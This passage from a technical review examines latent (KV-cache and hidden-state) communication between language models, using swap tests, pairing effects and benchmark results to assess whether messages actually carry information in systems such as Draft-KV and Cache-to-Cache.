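| System | Matched | Irrelevant facts | Mismatched | Zeroed | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 | +88.9 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 | +9.0 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 | +0.3 |

KVComm conveyed some of the facts. Its pairing effect was positive in every run, between 7.2 and 10.8 points, or about a tenth of the effect for LatentMAS. Cheng and colleagues tested the method at its 30 percent setting, which sent 11 of 36 layers. This setting did much worse than larger ones in Shi and colleagues' own experiments. With two fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model, the F1 score on HotpotQA was 0.23 without a message, 0.46 with 30 percent of the layers, 0.65 with 70 percent and 0.73 with the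 text itself. With a pair based on Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 0.13, 0.02, 0.41 and 0.53, so the small message was worse than none. KVComm might therefore have done far better in Cheng and colleagues' test with 70 percent of the layers.

For Cache-to-Cache, the pairing effect was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs, which gives no sign that any facts reached the receiver. The test with facts in a paragraph gave the same result. The adapter's output did affect the receiver, since zeroing it cut accuracy to 6 percent. One likely reason for the lack of a clear pairing effect is that both models read the same text during training, so the adapter never had to convey something that only the sender knew.

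The choice of models may also have mattered. Cheng and colleagues used the released adapter from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, while most of the published results for Cache-to-Cache are for a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both adapters on science questions. The small receiver answered 366 of 742 correctly with the message and 285 without it. The large receiver answered 598 correctly with the message and 617 without it, so its adapter did not help even on ordinary benchmarks. But even when a small receiver benefits, the benefit may not come from the right content. *Draft-KV* (2026) reports that released latent systems had system gains of up to 15.44 points but pairing effects of at most 0.60.

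Li and colleagues also tested a common argument for messages, that different set-ups get different questions right. They considered an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever the receiver produces one alone, with a written message or with a latent message. They then replaced the real messages with two inputs that contain no information about the answer: the question with its options reordered, and the question with another question's message. After they matched how often answers changed, the oracle still achieved a median of 76 percent of its original gain over the receiver alone. So when the receiver gets a question right only with a message, almost any disturbance might have changed its answer.

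### What a swap leaves open

A swap replaces the whole message, so a pairing effect doesn't show which part mattered. In LatentMAS, the cache includes the keys and values for the sender's prompt, which contained the made-up facts, as well as those for its latent steps. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that discards the prompt and passes on only the newest latent steps. Accuracy was then about 3.5 percent with both matched and mismatched messages. This suggests that the receiver had been using the sender's text through the cache rather than the "latent thoughts" that the system is known for. The evidence is limited because only about 19 percent of the outputs in this version had a readable answer.

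A narrower swap can identify which fact the receiver used, though not where in the vectors the sender encoded it. Gazzaev and colleagues changed a single fact in what the sender read and nothing else. In an artificial lookup task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases, and in 72.9 percent it gave the answer that followed from the new fact. In a second task with a larger model, it did so every time.

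For locating it, Zhang and Emu propose starting from a mismatched message and restoring one component *C* of the matched message at a time, such as the keys in one layer. They compare the log-probability advantage LD that the receiver gives the correct answer in each case:

restoration(*C*) = (LD_restored − LD_mismatched) / (LD_matched − LD_mismatched)

A score near 1 means that restoring this component is enough to recover the effect of the whole message. The paper defines the measure but reports no scores from it.

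A message can also strongly affect a receiver's answers while barely changing its average accuracy, because it corrects some answers and spoils others. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-4B answer questions independently, then revise their answers after a message from another copy. On MedQA, estimated accuracy was 69.9 percent after a message adapted from LatentMAS and 70.3 percent after a revision with no message. When the sender was right and the receiver wrong, the receiver corrected itself 70 percent of the time with the message and 7 percent without. When the sender was wrong and the receiver right, the receiver kept its correct answer 33 percent of the time with the message and 98 percent without.

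The same kind of cancellation could produce a pairing effect near zero. Comparing the answers themselves under matched and mismatched messages would reveal it, provided the researcher also checks how often answers change between two runs with the same message. Zhang and Emu made a related comparison by measuring how far each swap shifted the receiver's probabilities for its first token. Larger shifts did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B's probabilities sometimes shifted a lot on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge without a gain in accuracy, and on MATH-500 its accuracy improved even in runs where they barely shifted. In a long solution, the message may only make a difference many steps after the first token.

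## Channels trained to carry information the receiver lacks

Researchers can also use swap tests while designing a system, to check that the receiver depends on the right message. Three studies from 2026 trained channels for receivers that lack a fact, the question, or the ability to answer it. Two include swap tests. The third hides the question from the receiver, so a correct answer is evidence that the message conveyed the question.

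### Gains that survive the wrong message

*Draft-KV* first tests two earlier systems, Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS. With Qwen2.5-0.5B sending to Qwen3-0.6B, Cache-to-Cache had a system gain of 15.44 points on ARC-Challenge but a pairing effect of only 0.42. It gained 13.40 points on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, with a pairing effect of zero, and 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, with a pairing effect of −0.47. With Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS gained 4.86 points on ARC-Challenge and had a pairing effect of 0.60.

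Cache-to-Cache can gain this much without the right message because its adapter also reads the receiver's own cache and can learn to improve it regardless of what the sender's cache contains. When the researchers isolated this effect by averaging the adapter's output over messages from five other questions, the receiver kept 93 to 96 percent of the accuracy it had with matched messages. They also trained their own Cache-to-Cache adapters, and the largest pairing effect in 20 tests was 2.80 points.

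The LatentMAS result suggests that the pairing effect is more stable than the system gain. With the same model and benchmark, Zhang and Emu found a system gain of −0.63 points, while the scores from Cheng and colleagues imply a gain of −7.3 points. The pairing effects in the three studies were 0.60, 2.34 and 0.20 points. Different prompts and length limits can change the no-message score by several points, but they probably affect the scores with matched and mismatched messages about equally.

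A system that uses the sender's work should also improve when the sender does. In Cache-to-Cache, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter sender with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux by 29.85 points and the system's by 3.54 points. This comparison is weaker than it looks because none of these adapters helped the receiver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored 37.45 percent alone and slightly less even with the largest sender.

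### A message built from a draft answer

If both models read the same question, the sender's cache for that question gives the receiver no new facts. Draft-KV therefore has the sender first write a draft answer of up to 512 tokens, with a brief explanation followed by its choice. The system then runs the sender over the question and draft together and takes the keys and values at four layers, but only for the draft's positions. Those vectors also reflect the question, because the draft's tokens attend to it.

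At each of the four layers, two learned matrices convert the sender's keys and values to the receiver's dimensions:

*K̃* = *K*_S *W*_K and *Ṽ* = *V*_S *W*_V

The receiver reads the result through an extra attention branch, which it adds to its ordinary attention:

*H*′ = *H* + self-attention(*H*) + *g* · attention(*q*, *K̃*, *Ṽ*)

The queries *q* come from the receiver's existing weights, and *g* is a learned gate for each key-value head. The gates start at zero, so the receiver initially behaves as if there were no message. The branch has its own softmax, so the message doesn't compete with the receiver's text for attention weight, whereas it does when a system joins two caches.

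Both language models stay frozen. With a Qwen3 sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, each matrix converts 1,024 numbers per position into 128. The eight matrices and eight gates have 1.05 million trainable parameters in total, 348 times fewer than Cache-to-Cache. Qwen3-8B's drafts average 303 tokens, and a draft of that length becomes a message of about 0.6 MB.

Training has three stages. In the first, the sender reads a conversation and a reply to it, and the receiver has to reproduce the reply from the message alone. The researchers add a random key to each reply so that the receiver cannot guess all of it. In the second, the sender drafts its own reply, and the receiver sees the conversation and learns to produce the reference answer. The draft may be wrong, so copying it isn't always the best strategy. The third stage uses multiple-choice science questions and adds a penalty for harm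 from mismatched messages:

L = *N*_matched + 0.1 · max(*N*_mismatched − *N*_none − 0.1, 0)

*N* is the receiver's average loss per token on the correct answer in each condition. The second term is zero unless a mismatched message raises the loss by more than 0.1 compared with no message. It only reduces the harm from mismatched messages and never rewards a larger gap between matched and mismatched messages.

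### Larger senders

The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux, in percent, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver. The receiver scores 37.45 alone. "Draft as text" means the receiver reads the same draft in words.

| Sender | Sender alone | Draft as text | Matched message | Mismatched message | Average draft, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.19 | 42.56 | 46.11 | 36.59 | 85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.47 | 60.19 | 65.07 | 36.84 | 293 |
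| Qwen3-4B | 73.79 | 71.15 | 75.98 | 25.80 | 264 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.04 | 72.05 | 78.04 | 36.40 | 359 |

With the 8B sender, the system gain is 40.59 points and the pairing effect is 41.64, so almost all of the gain depends on the right message. Both effects were positive in all 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark where the models saw the same question. Better senders helped more. Longer drafts don't explain this, because the 4B model writes shorter drafts than the 1.7B model.

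Draft-KV beat the written draft in 33 of 35 combinations, by an average of 5.85 points. The researchers conclude that the vectors preserve information the words leave out. But Draft-KV's interface was trained on multiple-choice questions, while the receiver had no comparable training in using written drafts. A receiver fine-tuned to use them would be a fairer comparison.

### How much is the sender's answer

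The draft normally includes the sender's answer, and the sender, Qwen3-8B, is right 75.04 percent of the time by itself. A receiver that copied every answer would get 37.6 points of the system's 40.6-point gain.

With the 1.7B sender, the receiver answered 3,665 MMLU-Redux questions correctly, and the sender had already answered 92 percent of those correctly. The receiver missed only 96 of the 3,462 questions the sender got right, and it corrected 299 of the sender's 2,170 wrong answers, or 13.8 percent. The researchers present these corrections as evidence that the receiver does more than relay answers. The corrections do show that, but a random guess among four options would be right about 25 percent of the time, so the receiver probably repeated most of the sender's mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, the receiver corrected 24.1 percent of the sender's wrong answers, about the same as guessing.

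In five of the seven corrections that the paper examines, the receiver also got the right answer when working alone. One of the other two involved a question about whether 4*x* − 2 can be factored over the integers and over the rationals. The sender wrote down the right factorisation, 2(2*x* − 1), but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The receiver chose the right answer, which it could have done by luck but not by copying the sender's answer.

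The receiver might also respond differently to the letter of the sender's answer and to its text. In all three published examples of a mismatched message, the receiver chose the letter that was correct for the other question. If it always did this, mismatched accuracy would be about 25 percent, which is what the 4B sender produced on MMLU-Redux. With the other senders, accuracy was close to the receiver's own score, so the receiver must usually have ignored the letter from the other question. It might still copy the text of the sender's answer when the message matches the question, because text that answers a different question would match none of the options and have no effect. A direct test would hide the part of the draft that states the answer and send the rest. The system's attention mask would allow this, but *Draft-KV* includes no such test.

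In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li and colleagues separated the effect of a sender's answer from the effect of its reasoning, using written messages between copies of Qwen3-4B. On MedQA, receivers with a wrong answer corrected it 7 percent of the time when they revised it without a message, 39 percent when they saw only the sender's correct answer, and 80 percent when they also saw its reasoning. Reasoning also made wrong senders more persuasive. Receivers kept a correct answer 80 percent of the time when a wrong sender gave only its answer, but 42 percent when it also gave its reasoning. When both kinds of case were weighted equally, reasoning made no clear difference on any of the four benchmarks. If both models started wrong, the receiver found the right answer in at most 2.6 percent of cases, whether the message was text or latent. So messages between models with the same question mostly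 spread answers that one of them already has.

The best evidence that Draft-KV combines two models' abilities comes from a test with a stronger receiver. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-4B scored 71.64 percent alone and Qwen3-8B scored 75.04 percent, but the 4B model scored 79.94 percent with messages from the 8B model. Copying either model's answers would not produce that score. However, reading the draft as text produced most of the same gain, with a score of 78.96 percent.

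### Evidence split between the models

The researchers also tested receivers that held only part of the evidence. They randomly split the supporting facts for questions from two multi-step datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, between sender and receiver. One question asks who created the show that featured parody advertisements for "Happy Fun Ball". The sender's facts identified the show as *Saturday Night Live*, but it gave the wrong creator. The receiver's facts identified Lorne Michaels as the creator of *Saturday Night Live*, but without a message it answered with the name of the show. With the matched message, it answered correctly.

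Across 14 combinations of models and datasets, however, the system gained only 2.51 points on average, compared with 24.24 when both models saw the full question and its options. In six of the 14, the receiver did better without a message. Strong senders were more useful. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, exact matches on HotpotQA rose from 32.28 to 42.48 percent, compared with 34.59 percent for the written draft.

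One pair of models accounts for more than half of the total gain. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-0.6B went from 11.93 percent alone to 31.65 percent with messages from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored 32.28 percent alone. The receiver would score about the same if it copied the sender's answer. Splitting the evidence doesn't rule out copying, because the sender still drafts an answer and can sometimes get it right from its half or from memory.

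The average pairing effect was 13.49 points, but 10.98 of them came from mismatched messages lowering accuracy below what the receiver achieved alone.

### Four vectors between diffusion models

Gazzaev and colleagues used much smaller messages. Their agents are diffusion language models, which revise a masked text over several passes. An encoder compresses an agent's hidden states into four vectors of 128 numbers each, or 1 kB at 16 bits per number. In the larger model, Dream-7B, an adapter turns these vectors into four soft tokens and places them before the receiver's next input. The language models stay frozen, and each task has its own trained encoder and adapter.

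The lookup task splits chains of two to four invented facts between two copies of a small model, Tiny-A2D. The receiver was right 8.6 percent of the time with no message, 72.9 percent with a matched message and 9.3 percent with a mismatched one. The pairing effect of 63.6 points is almost the same as the system gain, because a receiver that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose from a mismatched message. Replacing one of the sender's facts usually changed the receiver's answer to match the new fact. These results are good evidence that the four vectors carry the relevant fact and that the receiver uses it.

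The result on QASC, the set of science questions where mismatched messages cut accuracy from 72.6 to 46.8 percent, is harder to interpret. In training, a classifier had to predict the correct option from the sender's message, so the encoder learned to preserve whatever pointed to an answer. The sender receives the question and options as well as its own fact, so it can predict an answer and pass that on. Every mismatched message came from a question with a different correct option, so following it was always a mistake. The 25.8-point drop shows that the receiver follows the message, but not that the sender's fact reached the receiver, because a message that encoded only "option D" would have the same effect. The paper doesn't report the sender's own accuracy, which would indicate how well the receiver could do by copying the sender's answer.

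### When to send the message

Gazzaev and colleagues also varied the timing of messages. In one task for Dream-7B, agent 0 must give the code for one of ten slots. Agent 0 knows which slot, but agent 1 has the table of codes, so agent 0 has to send a request before agent 1 can send a useful reply. Accuracy was 100 percent with both messages. With a single exchange just before the answer, it was 10.8 percent, close to the 9.8 percent with no communication, because agent 1 wrote its message before receiving the request.

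On QASC, the single late exchange reached 87.8 percent, 7.0 points more than four rounds of exchange (95 percent interval 4.4 to 9.6 points), and took three passes through the model instead of nine. Each agent can interpret its own fact without help, and Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disrupt this work with unfinished results. If the messages mainly convey guesses, agents that influence each other from the start may also settle on the same wrong option, whereas two independent guesses can correct each other.

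These results support sending a message early when the other agent needs it to begin its work, and late when both agents can work separately. But the paper reports no test with mismatched messages for the late exchange, so it is unclear how much of that exchange's 15.2-point gain over no message comes from the message's content and how much from having any message at all.

### Ranking the parts of a cache

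Chen and colleagues built their dense latent communication system after testing how much of a cache the receiver needs. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B needed only 10 of the 288 key-value groups when it could see the question, but did poorly even with 150 when it couldn't. The result with 150 groups depends on which ones they kept.

To choose them, they switched off a random 5 percent of the sender's 1,152 query heads, about 58 at a time, and measured accuracy on 100 problems. After 200 such runs, they fitted a linear model that predicts the change in accuracy from the heads that were off:

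minimise (1/2*M*) ‖*y* − *y*₀ − *Φx* − *b*‖² + *α* Σ|*x*ᵢ|

Here *M* is the number of runs, *y* lists their accuracies, *y*₀ is the accuracy with all heads on, *Φ* records which heads were off in each run and *b* is a constant. The weight *x*ᵢ estimates the effect of switching off head *i*, so a strongly negative weight means the head is important. The last term, the Lasso penalty, sets most of the weights to zero. A key-value group's score is the sum of the weights of the four query heads that share it.

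The ranking is rough because each head was turned off in only about ten runs, and the standard error of an accuracy near 90 percent on 100 problems is about three points, probably more than most single heads contribute. Many of the lower-ranked heads had weights at or near zero, so their order is partly arbitrary. The ranking did matter at 50 groups with the question visible, where accuracy was 87.6 percent with the chosen groups and 60.5 percent with random ones. Ten random groups had given 88.4 percent, so adding more random groups lowered accuracy, and the receiver seems to be more accurate with a nearly empty message than with a partly erased one.

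The low scores with up to 150 groups kept may have a similar cause. All the groups at a position come from hidden states for the same text, so several may hold the same information. The 150 remaining groups might still contain the whole question, but in a form that a receiver that normally receives complete caches cannot use. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the curve as a measure of sensitivity to this way of removing groups, not as the minimum size of a message.

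### Converting complete caches between models

The adapter converts the whole cache because the receiver did badly with an incomplete one. It has a small network for each of the receiver's key-value groups, and each network takes its input from a sender layer at about the same relative depth. These models mark a token's position by rotating its key, so the adapter first undoes the sender's rotation and later applies the receiver's.

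In the first phase of training, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed itself:

L_rec = Σ (‖*K̃* − *K*_R‖² + ‖*Ṽ* − *V*_R‖²)

The sum runs over all layers and groups. This pushes the adapter to preserve everything the receiver normally stores about a text, whether or not a particular question needs it. In the second phase, the receiver has to write a worked solution from the converted cache. It also sees the question in half of the examples, and in the other half it has only the message. The sender reads the question but never writes anything, so the message contains its encoding of the question and no worked-out answer.

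The next table shows accuracy in percent when the receiver sees the question along with the message, and when it has only the message.

| Sender → receiver | GSM8K, with question | GSM8K, message only | MMLU-Redux, with question | MMLU-Redux, message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → 4B | 91.8 | 91.4 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B → 8B | 93.0 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B → 8B | 93.0 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 67.8 |
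| Qwen3-14B → 4B | 91.1 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B → 14B | 93.9 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B → 14B | 94.1 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B → Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 55.7 |

A receiver cannot solve 91 percent of GSM8K's problems without knowing what they are, so nearly all of the question must have reached the receiver in usable form for the first two pairs. This accuracy is sufficient evidence without a swap test. When the receiver can see the question, accuracy is almost the same for every pair and does not show how much the Mistral message loses.

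The comparisons with other methods are less informative. When one Qwen3 model received only a message from another, Chen and colleagues' system beat text in 33 of 36 comparisons, but the text was whatever the sender wrote about the question. Text often scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests, presumably because the sender left out the options. The sender could have forwarded the question itself in fewer than 200 tokens.

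Qwen3-8B solved 82.0 percent of MATH-500 when it could see the question and also received messages from Qwen3-4B. Alone, Qwen3-8B solved 49.2 percent and Qwen3-4B solved 44.2 percent. The adapter had trained on worked solutions to similar problems, so it probably taught the receiver how to answer. The smaller model's reading of the question is unlikely to account for a 33-point gain. In a sample from six benchmarks, the receiver's answers were also less than half as long as when it worked alone, so fewer may have reached a length limit.

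The experiment in which two senders encode documents before any question exists has the same difficulty. With Qwen3-8B as the senders and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, 56.0 percent of answers on HotpotQA exactly matched the reference answers. The receiver scored 35.9 percent when it had all the documents as text, and 23.8 percent when labels named the agent that had read each one. As with Latent Cache Flow, the lead over the full text can't come from extra evidence, but it could come from the adapter's 5,000 training steps on HotpotQA. Receivers can also answer some of these questions from memory. Chen and colleagues didn't test the receiver without messages or with mismatched ones, so the results don't show how much the two documents contributed.

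### Need, readable content and wrong messages

The clearest effects of content in all three studies come from receivers that could not have done the task alone. But a receiver's need for information does not guarantee such an effect. One version of Draft-KV sent the sender's cache for the question instead of the draft, and retrained the adapter. The receiver was just as weak as before, but the pairing effect on MMLU-Redux fell from 28.23 points to 0.09, probably because a useful answer was much harder to extract from the question's cache than from that of a draft that stated one.

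Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a channel on split evidence in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*. Their adapter pools the caches of both models into a small shared memory, which it uses to adjust the receiver's cache. Across nine pairs of models and five datasets, it averaged 52.4 points, compared with 48.9 for text. But the choice of sender made almost no difference. With Llama-3.2-3B as the receiver, the average was 62.7 with messages from Qwen3-0.6B, 62.2 from Gemma-3-1B and 62.0 from a second copy of Llama. Perhaps even the smallest model encodes a paragraph well enough, or perhaps the adapter mainly improves the receiver's own cache, as in Cache-to-Cache. Their comparisons with text and with another adapter can't distinguish between these explanations.

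Training on the content of messages seems to help the receiver read them. All three main studies include such a stage, in which the message has to preserve a text, a cache or the correct option. Only Draft-KV was tested without this stage, which comes first in its training and teaches the receiver to reproduce a text. Skipping it lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 65.07 to 52.40 percent with the 1.7B sender.

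The studies differ most in whether the receiver sees wrong messages during training. Removing Draft-KV's penalty lowered matched accuracy by only about half a point but greatly changed how the receiver responded to mismatched messages. On held-out science questions, the receiver trained with the penalty gave each token of the correct answer a typical probability of 29 percent with no message and 18 percent with a mismatched one. Without the penalty in training, the probability with a mismatched message was about 2 percent. The pairing effect was also slightly larger without the penalty, because wrong messages did more damage. Maximising the pairing effect could therefore make the receiver easier to mislead.

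Gazzaev and colleagues trained on contrasting messages in the lookup task but don't describe doing so for QASC, where a wrong message lowered the receiver's score by 25.8 points. In Draft-KV, wrong messages lowered the score by an average of 1.41 points when both models saw the same question and 10.98 points when the evidence was split. The final stage of training used only shared questions, and a receiver with half the evidence may have no good way to detect that a message belongs to another question. These tests omit the wrong message a working system would receive most often, a mistaken draft about the right question. The penalty doesn't train the receiver to resist such drafts. On MMLU-Redux with the 1.7B sender, the receiver answered correctly in only 13.8 percent of these cases.

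## Why a receiver can fail to use information that is present

One version of Draft-KV sent the sender's cache for the question instead of a draft answer. Matched messages did no better than mismatched ones, although the cache contained everything the sender had computed while reading. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng et al.) traces failures of this kind to the point where a message enters the receiver's computation.

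### Which caches a receiver can read

Once a cache is in place, the receiver's frozen weights determine everything that follows: the attention over that cache, the later layers and the final scores. Deng and colleagues call this function from caches to next-token probabilities the receiver's readout map, *R*. Their reference point is the native cache *C*₀, which the receiver computes when it reads the full source input itself. The caches that work about as well as *C*₀ form the receiver's tolerable set:

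*T*(*M*, *ε*) = {*C* : *D*(*R*(*C*), *R*(*C*₀)) ≤ *ε*}

Here *M* is the receiver, *D* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and *ε* is the largest acceptable difference. For the building notes, the set contains every cache that lets the receiver output 4917 about as reliably as it would after reading the notes. A cache can encode 4917 perfectly and still lie outside the set. It can also be in one receiver's set but not another's.

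The tolerable set limits systems that replace the receiver's own cache with the message. In other systems, the receiver keeps its own cache and can also attend to the message, so the message can help even if the receiver could not work from it alone. Liu's survey concluded that designers can choose the type of vector and how to insert it largely independently. Deng and colleagues disagree, arguing that a system should add a foreign cache to the receiver's own but overwrite hidden states.

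### Why keys tolerate less than hidden states

They attribute the failure to the softmax in attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the keys. A key's score is its dot product with the query divided by √*d*. If queries and keys all have length 30 and *d* is 128, the score is 79.5 times the cosine between query and key. If the correct key has a cosine of 0.30 with the query and another key has 0.26, the correct key gets 96 percent of their combined weight. Rotating the correct key 4.7 degrees away from the query lowers its cosine to 0.22 and its share to 4 percent, although the old and new keys have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

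Large changes can also be harmless. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The damage comes from changes that reorder the keys by score.

Given a hidden state *h*, the next layer computes *h* + *f*(norm(*h*)). Because the layer adds *f*'s result to *h*, a small error in *h* stays about the same size. The altered state also reaches a softmax inside *f*, but only after the receiver's own projections have turned it into the kind of keys its queries were trained to work with.

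In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, hidden states remained usable down to a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the originals, while keys failed at 0.995. Deng and colleagues describe this as 20 times more headroom, which is the ratio of the two gaps below 1 (0.10 and 0.005). Measured as distances between vectors, the ratio is about 4.5.

They also checked whether the receiver amplifies errors in a cache on the way to its output. Random disturbances shrank by a half to two thirds, so general amplification is not the cause. But a disturbance in a random direction rarely lifts a wrong key above the right one, so this average is a poor guide to the effect of the most harmful directions.

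### A fact missing from the receiver's copy

Their main test uses passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Each answer appears in the passage and is at most four words long. The sender reads the full passage. The receiver, a copy of the same model, reads the passage with the answer blanked out, then gets something derived from the sender's vectors. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions.

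| What the receiver gets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage with the answer blanked out (floor) | 18.0 |
| Full passage (ceiling) | 66.5 |
| Nearest genuine keys in place of its own | 0.0 |
| Sender's cache beside its own, no training | 55.5 |
| Sender's cache beside its own, trained projections | 69.5 |

The substitute keys were the ones most similar to the true keys among 6,000 that the receiver had produced on other texts. They had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with the true keys, and their attention scores had a correlation of 0.892 with the true scores. Seven other ways of constructing keys scored between 0 and 20 percent. Substituting the nearest keys also failed on six more receivers from three model families, with accuracy never above 0.8 percent, although the smallest of these models could hardly answer the questions even with the full passage.

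A receiver that merely lacked the answer would have scored 18 percent, so the score of zero means the substitute keys also disrupted its use of the rest of the passage. When Deng and colleagues moved the keys gradually towards their neighbours, accuracy started at 18 percent rather than 66.5 and was at most 2 percent from the halfway point on. The starting value suggests that they altered a cache that didn't contain the answer. If so, the gradual test measured damage to the receiver rather than whether a fact could get through. A similarity of 0.826 is also low by their own measurements, since it corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees and keys already fail at about 6 degrees. The result is good evidence that keys tolerate little change, but it doesn't rule out that a better substitute would work.

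### Finding the right cache among several

Adding the sender's cache raised accuracy without training. When the sender had also read the blanked passage, accuracy was 18.5 percent, so the gain came from the answer. Because the sender and receiver are the same model, adding the cache is close to putting the full passage in front of the blanked one. Small trained changes to the receiver's query, key and value projections raised accuracy to 69.5 percent, statistically tied with the ceiling.

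The receiver did much worse when it had to pick the right cache from several. Without training, accuracy fell from 55.5 to 15.5 percent with caches from four senders, only one of which had read the relevant passage, and to 7.0 percent with eight senders. The cache with the answer was unchanged, so the information was still present and readable, but the receiver's attention went elsewhere. Projections trained on groups of four senders raised accuracy with eight senders to 39.5 percent. Some of those correct answers were guesses, because the trained receiver also got about 23 percent right when no sender had the answer.

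Deng and colleagues then tested these projections, trained only on the receiver's own caches, with other versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B as senders, again in groups of four. With the instruction-tuned version, whose caches have a cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the receiver's, accuracy was 55.0 percent, the same as with the receiver's own caches. Accuracy was 13.0 percent with the programming version (similarity 0.9933) and 10.0 percent with the mathematics version (0.9810), neither reliably different from controls without the answer. Three models are too few to say exactly how similar the caches must be, but the caches of two descendants of one base model can evidently differ too much for the projections to work.

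### Overwriting hidden states

In one test, the receiver's hidden states at the blank were overwritten in a single layer with the sender's hidden states at the answer, without any training. On 120 questions, with a floor of 20.0 percent and a ceiling of 74.2 percent, the receiver got 53.3 to 56.7 percent right with the overwrite at layer 4, 8 or 12. Overwriting the same positions with the receiver's own states left accuracy at 20.0 percent.

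This method requires knowing where to write the state. Deng and colleagues located the blank by comparing the two versions of the passage token by token, and they chose the layer from a set they had tried. A deployed receiver would have neither version and might not know that anything was missing. They therefore present the result as a measure of whether a receiver can use a correctly placed state, not as a method for real systems. At layers 16 and 20, a control with mismatched states also scored over 40 percent, so only the results from the earlier layers avoid this confound.

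Overwriting at layer 12 gave 56.7 percent accuracy on all 120 questions, about two thirds of the way from floor to ceiling. The paper reports that overwriting there reaches the ceiling of 74.2 percent, but the matching 74.2 percent accuracy covers only the 89 questions that the receiver answers correctly with the full passage. On those questions, the ceiling is 100 percent by definition. The untrained added cache covered about three quarters of the distance from floor to ceiling in its own test, so these experiments don't show that hidden states are the better medium.

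The comparison between overwriting and adding hidden states is also uneven. Adding them gave at most 43.8 percent on the 89 questions, but the added vector mixed three senders' states, which may have diluted the answer.

### Caches with the same shape

Swapping whole caches between different models gives a more mixed picture. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B produce caches of the same shape, so one model's cache fits into the other's slots. The same holds for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. *Think Before You Speak* had both models in a pair read the same question and then made the receiver answer from the sender's cache, from its own, or from a weighted average of the two:

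(*K*, *V*) = *θ* (*K*, *V*)_sender + (1 − *θ*) (*K*, *V*)_receiver

The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge in percent. The last column is for the value of *θ* that scored best on the test questions.

| Sender → receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Sender's cache only | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → 4B | 87.0 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-4B → 8B | 91.2 | 87.0 | 39.2 | 91.7 |
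| Qwen3-1.7B → 0.6B | 52.7 | 73.9 | 24.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 1.7B | 73.9 | 52.7 | 23.7 | 74.7 |

The first row shows that substituting a cache can work. This may be because swapping the whole cache changes all the keys together, so their ranking for a given query can stay the same even if each key has changed a lot. Keys taken from unrelated texts lack this consistency.

That doesn't explain why the reverse swap did so much worse. The queries come from the receiver, so the 4B model's queries apparently suit the 8B model's keys better than the 8B model's queries suit the 4B model's keys, but the paper doesn't identify a cause. A matching shape is not enough, since both swaps between the smaller models did no better than guessing.

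The receiver also has to do little to reach 83.5 percent. The paper scores the most likely option letter directly after the prompt, so the 4B model makes only one prediction from the 8B model's cache. That cache may already encode the 8B model's answer, so the score doesn't show that the 4B model could use the cache to work through a problem.

Averaging the two models' caches shows how much a receiver's own cache can change before the receiver can no longer read it. The 1.7B model's cache was useless to the 0.6B model by itself, but mixing 20 percent of it into the 0.6B model's own cache raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.1 percent. At 50 percent, accuracy fell to 39.0 percent.

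The paper's main claim, that an average can beat both models, depends on choosing *θ* with the test questions. With the value that did best on 1,000 training questions, the 4B model with the 8B model's cache scores 91.2 percent on ARC-Challenge and 84.4 percent on OpenBookQA. The 8B model alone scores 91.2 and 85.0 percent, and the 4B model alone scores 87.0 and 78.0 percent. Without a test that mixes in the cache for a different question, it isn't clear how much of the improvement over the 4B model alone comes from what the 8B model computed from the question.

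### What a trained adapter changes

Training can make even the difficult direction work. With the adapter from Chen and colleagues' dense latent communication, Qwen3-8B answered 74.6 percent of MMLU-Redux questions correctly from Qwen3-4B's converted cache, without seeing the question. In a separate study, it answered 35.6 percent correctly from the unconverted cache. The studies use different prompts and scoring, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

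Training the adapter to reproduce the receiver's own cache moves the keys into directions that the receiver's queries already fit. At this stage, an error that changes which of two keys a query matches better adds no more to the loss than a harmless error of the same size. Once the adapter trains on worked answers, such an error adds more to the loss because it changes the answer.

Deng and colleagues gave their receivers far less help. For a sender from another model family, GPT-Neo-1.3B, they used a fixed linear map fitted to 40 examples and then trained the receiver's projections on 200 questions. No version did better than its control. They conclude that agents should attend to one another's state rather than replace it, but the trained adapter replaces it successfully. Their narrower claim, that none of the substitutes they could construct worked, is easier to defend.

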